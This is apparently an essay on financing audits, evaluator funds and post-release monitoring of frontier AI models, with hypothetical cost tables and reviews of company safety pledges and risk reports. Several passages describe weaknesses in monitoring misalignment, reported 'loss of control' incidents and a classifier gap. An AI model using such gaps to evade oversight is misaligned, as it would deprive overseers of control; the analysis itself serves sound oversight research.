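An evaluator's conclusion can go out of date quickly, so a fund also has to decide how often to pay for a new one. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that changes to a model, the software around it or its users can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that each finding state its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them fails. An audit of Claude Code's system prompt in March 2026, for example, would have expired when Anthropic changed the prompt in April.

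*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that how often something is checked should depend on how quickly it changes. Auditors would study slow-changing areas, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review. Automated tools would continuously monitor the model's behaviour and settings for changes.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes four AI assurance levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-4, they could rule out materially significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so *Frontier AI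 Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced.

Audit findings can go out of date even at a high assurance level. An auditor who could rule out deception in January would still have to check again after a major change in June. A fund would therefore have to pay for thorough audits and for repeating them, and a fixed budget might force it to choose between the two.

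Charnock and colleagues also want embedded assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Continuous work would let evaluators test whether a fix still held months later. It also takes time from the developer's staff, although standard contracts and a dedicated contact at the company could reduce the time needed.

By a rough calculation, year-round teams with added investigations could cost nearly four times as much as four-month visits. NPR lists six companies whose executives signed the White House accord. If each hosted a six-person team for four months a year, the teams would cost about $5.6 million at AVERI's cost per person. Keeping all 36 people there all year would cost about $16.7 million. Two investigations a year at each company, with $400,000 of computing per investigation, would add $4.8 million and bring the total to about $21.5 million.

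The $21.5 million still leaves out computing for routine tests and automated monitoring. But the industry could afford that amount, which is only slightly more than the $20 million a year that a single hypothetical developer would spend on its own monitoring at a 2% overhead.

### How to set the fee

Who pays depends as much on what the fee is based on as on the rate. Capital spending is easy to find in many companies' accounts, and a fee set as a percentage of it would grow as the industry built more data centres. But a developer that rents its computing may report little capital spending. Spending on new data centres is also a poor measure of how many older models a company still has in service. The two developers in the table are hypothetical.

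| | Developer A, which builds data centres | Developer B, which rents computing |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending per year | $80 billion | $2 billion |
| Models in service | 4 | 12 |
| Fee at 0.05% of capital spending | $40 million | $1 million |
| Fee at $2 million per model | $8 million | $24 million |

Developer B has three times as many models to check but pays one fortieth as much under the first formula. Charging per model would match the fee to the work more closely, and retiring a model would reduce both. However, Developer B could try to cut its bill by presenting several models as versions of one. Kalkar and colleagues would also count material changes, which partly avoids this problem but gives developers a reason to describe a change as minor. The administrator would need access to technical records to check these claims.

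Even if the 0.05% rate applied to everything Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure, it would raise only about $9 million a year from the company, based on its spending in the first half of 2026. Anthropic expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year alongside Accenture. That investment is meant to build capacity and may cover much more than assessments, so the two sums aren't equivalent, but the comparison suggests that the largest developers could afford a much higher rate.

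Small developers couldn't always afford to pay for outside checks through a common fund. A $2 million fee would be 4% of revenue for a company with $50 million in sales, but only 0.004% for one with $50 billion. A sliding scale would help, but assessing the small company's model might cost nearly as much as assessing the large one's. If ten small developers each needed a $2 million assessment and paid a tenth of its cost, three large developers would have to cover the remaining $18 million, or $6 million each.

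Large companies might object to paying for checks on their rivals. Exempting small developers would avoid that objection, but if one of them released a dangerous model, it would go unchecked. Kalkar and colleagues would rather base the need for an assessment on how people use a system and what harm it could cause. They also expect businesses that adopt AI to contribute eventually, which would spread the cost but give the fund's administrator many more bills to collect.

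### Too few evaluators to choose from

A fund can raise money faster than evaluators can train people. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million, according to CNBC, so the field can expand. But Vals AI tests how models perform industry-specific tasks, and that work does not automatically prepare people to investigate a model that deceives its developer.

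The 36 people in the calculation above would be most of METR's full-time staff. Developers could also make the shortage worse. One proposal in the autumn talks would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but each company would need its own team of evaluators.

With so few candidates, assigning evaluators independently may change little. If only one group can do a job, the committee will pick the group the developer would have picked. Rotation also has a drawback, because a new team has to learn the developer's systems. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators who already know those systems to respond faster after an incident. The fund might do better to rotate some members of a team each year and keep the rest.

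The account for new entrants could help over several years by paying for training and shared tests. But in its first years, a large fund might mainly raise the salaries of people who already do this work. The money also wouldn't make weak methods reliable. Researchers told NPR that test results are often little help in predicting how a model will behave outside the test, and that evaluation gets harder as AI systems become more complex.

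### Could the industry capture the fund?

Companies that can't choose their evaluator may try to influence the people who do. They could lobby over fee levels, offer administrators jobs or press for a narrow definition of what needs an assessment. A large developer might even support expensive requirements if they burdened its smaller competitors more. Kalkar and colleagues would keep companies off the governing body and the allocation committee but let them give technical advice on requests for bids, which could shape the questions before any evaluator applied.

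Paying evaluators through a common fund would also leave their personal ties to developers in place. Kalkar and colleagues cite concerns that evaluators and developers' staff often share social networks and ideas about which AI risks matter. METR refuses money from AI companies, but David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reports. A fund could require people to declare such ties and step aside from some decisions, but in a small field it could not exclude everyone who had them.

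A single fund could also make evaluators too dependent on its administrator. At present, an evaluator that angers OpenAI can still work with Anthropic or live on donations. If the fund became the main source of money, an evaluator that fell out with the administrator could lose nearly all its work. Published rules, appeals and the annual audit would reduce this risk. Donors should also remain free to finance evaluators outside the fund, so that someone independent can investigate the fund's decisions.

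Computing needs to be handled separately because only the developer can provide access to a model it keeps private. Even a well-funded evaluator has to buy access from the company it is assessing. The fund could pay for the computing at a price fixed at the developer's cost. Some of the money would go back to the companies that contributed it, but the evaluator would no longer depend on the developer to donate access.

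### Money for unscheduled work

A fund could meet all these tests and still provide too little for released models if it paid only for scheduled assessments, just as the early drug fees paid for reviews but not for later safety work. The protected reserve in the plan by Kalkar and colleagues would help prevent this.

The reserve would have to be large. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Investigating all 80 on the scale of the Hugging Face investigation would use $32 million of computing, more than the $21.5 million budget in the earlier calculation, though most would presumably need much less work.

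The reserve would also have to pay out quickly. Evaluators might need weeks to write plans and bid, and the committee would need time to compare them, whereas Anthropic's review of the Fable 5 bypass took only about two weeks. The fund could keep a few evaluators on standby, with contracts, security checks and access agreed in advance. They would cost money in quiet months, as a developer's own on-call staff do. Payment by milestone would also need adjusting, because continuous monitoring has no final report. The administrator could pay for each quarterly report instead.

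Much of the evidence needed to open the reserve would come from the developer's own monitoring. If a developer monitored an old model poorly, it would find fewer problems, and the reserve might stay closed when the model most needed attention. The fund could guard against this by setting aside part of the core account for random tests of models that had been in service for at least a year, but it could not replace the developer's monitoring.

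Kalkar and colleagues want the law to specify in advance what happens to the fund's unspent money. If developers got back the money left in the reserve each year, they would profit from every incident that went uninvestigated. Carrying the balance forward would remove that incentive and leave more money for a year with several serious incidents.

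## How could a developer commit money for years ahead?

A common fund would pay outside evaluators, but the developer would still have to pay for its own monitoring, re-testing and incident response. Its managers can approve that spending at launch and cut it six months later. The developer could make such cuts harder by reserving a share of its resources for safety, by tying the work to fixed dates, or by setting money aside when it releases a model.

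### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling future AI systems smarter than any human. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team didn't look after released models, but this is the best-documented case of a frontier developer promising to reserve resources for safety.

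*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received close to 20%. The team's computing came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but managers routinely turned this team down. Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation puts the team's share at about 1 to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

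OpenAI had also never settled how to count the 20%. One person told Kahn that the pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. The table applies these readings to a company that starts with 100 units of computing a year and doubles its capacity annually, which is an invented growth rate.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
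|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's total computing | 100 units | 200 units | 400 units | 800 units |
| 20 units every year | 20% of total | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

The pledge covered only the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so under any interpretation the team would have had no more than 2.5% of OpenAI's total computing by the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team 1% in the first year and still said it was on schedule.

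The team lasted ten months. Its co-leader Ilya Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 and, according to Kahn's sources, played no part in the team's work after Altman returned. Most of these sources said the team's shortage of computing then got worse, because nobody left on the team had enough influence to argue for more. One said the problems had existed from the start. Jan Leike, the other co-leader, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. Goldman and Kahn (2024) cite a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was merging the team's work into its wider research.

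OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model, and they stressed rigorous testing. Later in 2024, OpenAI told US senators that the 20% had always been meant for safety work across the whole company and that it was keeping the commitment. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI published no account of the computing power it had assigned.

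OpenAI could withdraw the pledge without announcing it, because managers only had to keep refusing requests each quarter. A more reliable promise would state an amount for each quarter, define what counts towards it, and give the safety team someone outside research management to complain to. A published log of computing use, like the one Dean and Larsen propose, would let outsiders see a shortfall within months.

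### A minimum share for safety

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic conservatively estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one week in July 2026. Budgets and computing are different measures, but a one-third minimum would require a large change even from a company that advertises its safety work.

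A research minimum might not do much for released models. Filters on customer traffic are a running cost of the product, not research, so a developer could meet the minimum without monitoring anything. It could also spend the whole required third on controlling future models, as OpenAI meant the Superalignment team to do. To fund work after release, the minimum would have to specify that work, for example by reserving money for models that had been in service for more than six months.

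Companies would also have some freedom to choose which work to label as safety. Anthropic counted research as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally, but a developer trying to reach a legal minimum would have an incentive to count it as safety research. If the minimum covered research but not incident response, a developer could cut incident response to pay for research, much as the FDA cut unprotected work to pay for protected work.

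A reserve set as a percentage of the budget also falls when the budget does. A developer that reserved 5% of a $1 billion research budget would set aside $50 million. If it then cut the research budget to $400 million, the reserve would shrink to $20 million, even though the developer's released models might have as many users as before. A fixed sum would avoid that problem but would shrink relative to the budget while the company was growing.

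A developer could instead give the money away. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists a recent 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund among the decisions that Dario Amodei says cost Anthropic a lot. A trust that funds monitoring could hold shares in the same way, and managers couldn't take them back in a bad quarter. But the shares would lose value when the company was in trouble, which is also when it would be most likely to cut its safety teams. So the trust would need to sell some shares early and hold safer investments.

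### Reports that fall due without a launch

A deadline can also lead a developer to fund safety work. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a trial report on whether the models it had deployed by that summer might act against human intentions (misalignment) and contribute to a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described it as practice for obligations the company might later take on, and judged the risk very low but not fully negligible.

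In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company now plans to produce a risk report covering its models as a group every three to six months. Staff therefore have to gather evidence about existing models even if Anthropic releases nothing new in that period.

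The second report came out on August 14, 2026, and ran to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, describes what had changed since February. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, and revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The gap must have opened by the previous September, so the reporting schedule gave Anthropic an occasion to correct the record but had not ensured that the February report caught the problem.

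The reports also concentrate on the newest models. According to its table of contents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to misalignment, and about one of those pages covers models other than Mythos 5 and a second model, which the company calls Model 2. This is partly reasonable, because less capable models are less likely to cause a catastrophe by acting on their own. But focusing on new models does little to address the other harms an old model can cause.

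### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed these reports from the start, and its publications list shows five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. METR (2026) concluded in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI systems automating AI research. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the company had more work to do on a report it had already published.

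In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's August report that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested.

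If the models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, the same level of monitoring will protect people less as models improve, so a budget that was adequate in 2026 may be too small in 2027.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), including to extensive data that Anthropic has not published. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

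Both reviews assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15, and appeared 97 and 113 days later. By then the company had released Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 followed four days after the second review. Reviews every six months can still catch lasting weaknesses, such as poor monitoring, but they are too slow to catch a fault in one version of a product.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, raises a more basic doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could prove false. A company can therefore meet a deadline with a long report that doesn't give a reliable answer. Cotra proposes that companies publish more of the underlying evidence, which would also let researchers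 outside the official review find mistakes.

### Who can move the deadline

As thezvi points out, Anthropic may change its policy at any time, and the February rewrite had already weakened an important promise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic had earlier said it would delay development that might be dangerous. Under the new version, it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The August report lists further changes since February, including to the dates the reports cover and the rules for reviewing them.

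The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, is a possible check on the company. It could ask for an outside review of the August report, but had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The trust also comments on Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, which the company intends to publish every year. That report would be a natural place to publish yearly spending on released models, which would give the trust a specific figure to ask about.

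Anthropic has finished some safety projects before their deadlines. In February 2026 it set a deadline of January 1, 2027 to build an internal system that could find ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report such bypasses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached the goal on October 6, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. The system should make it cheaper to re-test older models, since it can try new attacks on each of them. Anthropic's record is mixed, though, because the Moonshot R&D project fell behind schedule the same year.

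A law would make the dates harder to move. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's present steps as voluntary and proposes legislation that would require risk assessments. The EU Code already calls for signatories to provide updates every six months on their most capable models. Neither the proposal nor the Code sets how much a developer must spend on finding the evidence.

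### An auditor who reports to the board

An internal audit team checks whether a company's controls work and answers to the board of directors, whereas the people who write a risk report usually answer to the managers who set their budget. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer could set up such a team. A chief audit executive assesses the company's risks and proposes a plan, usually for the next 12 months, which the board approves. A manager who wanted to skip an audit of the monitoring team would then have to ask the board to change the plan.

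Most work on released models is what Gomez and colleagues call system-level auditing. Auditors check whether logs capture the right events, whether alerts reach someone who can act, and whether the response team can contain a problem under real conditions. These audits cost less than testing the model itself because people with ordinary IT and security experience can do much of the work. The findings also stay valid longer because companies change their logging systems less often than their models.

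The usual audit timetable is a poor fit for AI. Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year, moderate risks every 12 to 24 months and low risks every 24 to 36 months. If auditors had rated the monitoring of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as low-risk, the model's 14 months in service could have passed between two audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest more frequent checks in the riskiest areas and, after an incident, an unscheduled review, which takes about six to eight weeks. They warn that too many audits would take safety staff away from their work.

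They also favour keeping the chief audit executive inside the company and bringing in outside specialists. An employee can see secrets that a developer wouldn't give a contractor, but people outside the company may not trust it to audit itself. The credit agency Equifax shows how an audit can find the right documents in place and still miss the problem. It had risk registers and incident policies, but it left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers used them in 2017.

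An auditor can't allocate money, but a quarterly audit of the 20% pledge would have shown OpenAI's board early that the team was short of computing power, or at least that nobody had defined the target. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that internal or external checks at frontier developers yet cover company-wide controls of this kind. The EU Code requires signatories to make someone responsible for reporting to the board on whether risk management is adequate, which may encourage more of them to try such audits.

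### Paying for three years at release

A developer could also refuse to launch a model until it had set aside money for safety work after the release. The safety team would write a plan covering the model's expected time in service, the filters, the dates for re-testing, the people on call and an allowance for investigations. Finance staff would estimate the plan's cost, and whoever approved the launch would have to confirm that the money was available. Safety teams have the most influence just before a release, so that is a sensible time for them to secure the later budget. No frontier developer appears to have published a plan of this kind.

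At a 2% overhead, the hypothetical developer described earlier spends $20 million a year on monitoring and $10 million on investigations and on-call staff. To cover $30 million at the end of each of three years, with the reserve earning 5%, it would need:

30/1.05 + 30/1.05² + 30/1.05³ = 28.6 + 27.2 + 25.9 = $81.7 million

| | Interest earned | Paid out | Left in the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | n/a | n/a | $81.7 million |
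| End of year 1 | $4.1 million | $30 million | $55.8 million |
| End of year 2 | $2.8 million | $30 million | $28.6 million |
| End of year 3 | $1.4 million | $30 million | $0 |

The sum is less than $90 million because the money earns interest before it is spent. With a 1% return, the developer would need about $88 million. Misjudging how long the model will stay in service or how much it will be used would change the sum more than misjudging the interest rate. A fourth year of service would add almost $25 million. If use doubled every year, and the cost of the filters with it, the yearly bills would be $30 million, $50 million and $90 million, and the reserve would need about $152 million. The developer should therefore top up the reserve as use grows, perhaps by paying in a fixed percentage of its inference spending each quarter.

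If the money stays in the developer's own account, the directors can vote to spend it on something else. An independent trust could hold it instead and pay the monitoring team each quarter after checking that the previous quarter's work was done. The developer would lose the use of $82 million, which a large company could easily afford but a small one might not.

### What mines and reactors can teach

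Governments have long made companies pay in advance for duties that continue after the income stops. A 1977 federal law requires American coal companies to post a bond before they get a permit to mine. If a company abandons the mine, the regulator uses the bond to restore the land. Owners of American nuclear reactors must show that they can pay for dismantling them. Many build up a trust fund outside their control while the reactor is earning money, and they must report its balance at least every two years.

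Some states let coal companies guarantee clean-up costs with "self-bonds", which were essentially a company's own promise to pay. Several of the largest coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with self-bonds covering well over $1 billion of clean-up. A monitoring reserve that existed only as a line in an AI developer's accounts would have the same weakness, because it would depend on the developer staying solvent.

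An AI developer could buy a bond from a surety company, which guarantees other firms' obligations for a fee. The surety would promise to pay up to $82 million if the developer stopped monitoring its model. At an assumed fee of 2%, the bond would cost about $1.6 million a year. The developer would still pay for monitoring out of its normal budget, but it wouldn't have to set aside the whole sum in advance. The surety would probably try to recover any payment from the developer, so it would want to check the developer's finances before issuing the bond.

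The comparison with mining has limits. Engineers can inspect a mine and estimate the cost of filling it in, and the job eventually ends. Nobody has comparable experience of what safety work a frontier model needs in its third year. The mining regulator can also refuse a permit, but no American regulator licenses the release of a frontier model. A legislature would have to create the duty, define a failure to monitor clearly enough for a surety to price it, and decide who would receive the money.

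### Insurance covers a different cost

An insurer pays for losses after they occur, so a policy does not itself fund monitoring. The policy can encourage monitoring if the insurer charges less for a well-monitored model or requires regular tests as a condition of cover. The insurer would also have its own money at stake when judging the quality of the tests.

However, the discount may be too small to cover the cost of monitoring. In the earlier example, monitoring that cost $20 million a year saved the developer only $6 million, because it bore a tenth of the harm. An insurer that took over the developer's share could justify a discount of about $6 million, so the developer would still save money by not monitoring. If the law made the developer liable for all the harm, the discount could reach $60 million and monitoring would pay for itself. Whether insurance gives a developer enough reason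 to monitor therefore depends mostly on how much of the harm it is liable for.

Insurers also have little past data to set a price with. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related losses from some business policies. A developer that can't buy cover for a catastrophe gets no price signal from insurance.

### Retired models

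Once a hosted model stops answering requests, the developer no longer has to filter its traffic, but some duties remain. Harm may come to light a year later, investigators may need old logs, and a few customers may still use the model on dedicated capacity. The retired model brings in little or no money to pay for this work.

Reserving a share of the safety budget doesn't help much, because work on the retired model has to compete for that money with work on models that are about to launch. Internal auditors could easily put the retired model at the bottom of their list. A separate reserve funded at release works better, since the developer sets the money aside while it still expects income. Suppose the remaining work costs $2 million a year for five years after a three-year service life. If the reserve earns 5% a year, the developer would need another $7.5 million at release, bringing the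 total to about $89 million. Insurance can also cover late claims, but many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so the developer would have to keep renewing the policy or buy an extension.

A model that is still available but has few customers may be harder to look after, because people can still misuse it. The developer could retire it early to save money. That would probably reduce the risk, but it would disrupt the remaining customers.

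### A developer that fails

If the developer goes bankrupt, a commitment to spend a percentage of its budget soon provides no money, and the staff who write risk reports lose their jobs. Creditors may also claim a reserve held in the company's own name. A properly separated trust or a bond would survive, so somebody would still have money to continue the work.

Even with $82 million from a bond, a regulator couldn't monitor a hosted model without its logs, its filters and people who understood them. The plan made at release should therefore name a successor and give it the right to take over the records and safety tools.

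If the developer switches off the servers, most of the need for monitoring ends. A sale is harder to handle, because the buyer could keep the model running with a smaller safety team. A trust could hold the buyer to the original plan if the developer had made that plan a condition of any transfer. Cloud companies that offer the model to their own customers would need similar terms, since they might be able to keep it available for some time after the developer had closed.

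### Copies nobody can watch

Open-weight models are the hardest case for all of these arrangements. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) studies llama.cpp, a free program for running such models on people's own machines. The program stored a model's parameters less precisely, which made a 7-billion-parameter model small enough to fit in an ordinary computer's memory. By March 2026 it supported 17 kinds of hardware set-up, and popular programs such as Ollama and LM Studio relied on it.

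The developer can't monitor these copies, but a reserve could still pay evaluators to keep testing the original model and its most popular modified versions, follow reports of misuse, and publish filters for businesses to install. They could also warn users through the sites that distribute models. Hugging Face is an obvious partner because it hosts many open models and took on llama.cpp's founding team in February 2026. Lee and colleagues worry that such changes give hardware makers and distributors too much control over supposedly open technology, and they call for lasting public funding for the software. The same concentration of control would make it easier to warn users, though it wouldn't remove the copies they had already downloaded.

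An open-weight model also has no retirement date at which the reserve could end. If the work cost $5 million a year and the reserve earned 5%, the developer would need about $39 million at release to fund ten years of it, and $100 million to fund it forever. A large technology company could find that much, but a university or a small start-up could not, so a strict rule would leave open-weight releases to the richest developers. A surety would be reluctant to guarantee a duty with no end date, and an insurer would struggle to trace harm to one model among many altered copies.

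The developer's last chance to prevent misuse of these models is before it publishes the parameters, because it can't withdraw the copies if a later test goes badly. Testing before release should therefore get a larger share of the safety budget than it would for a hosted model.
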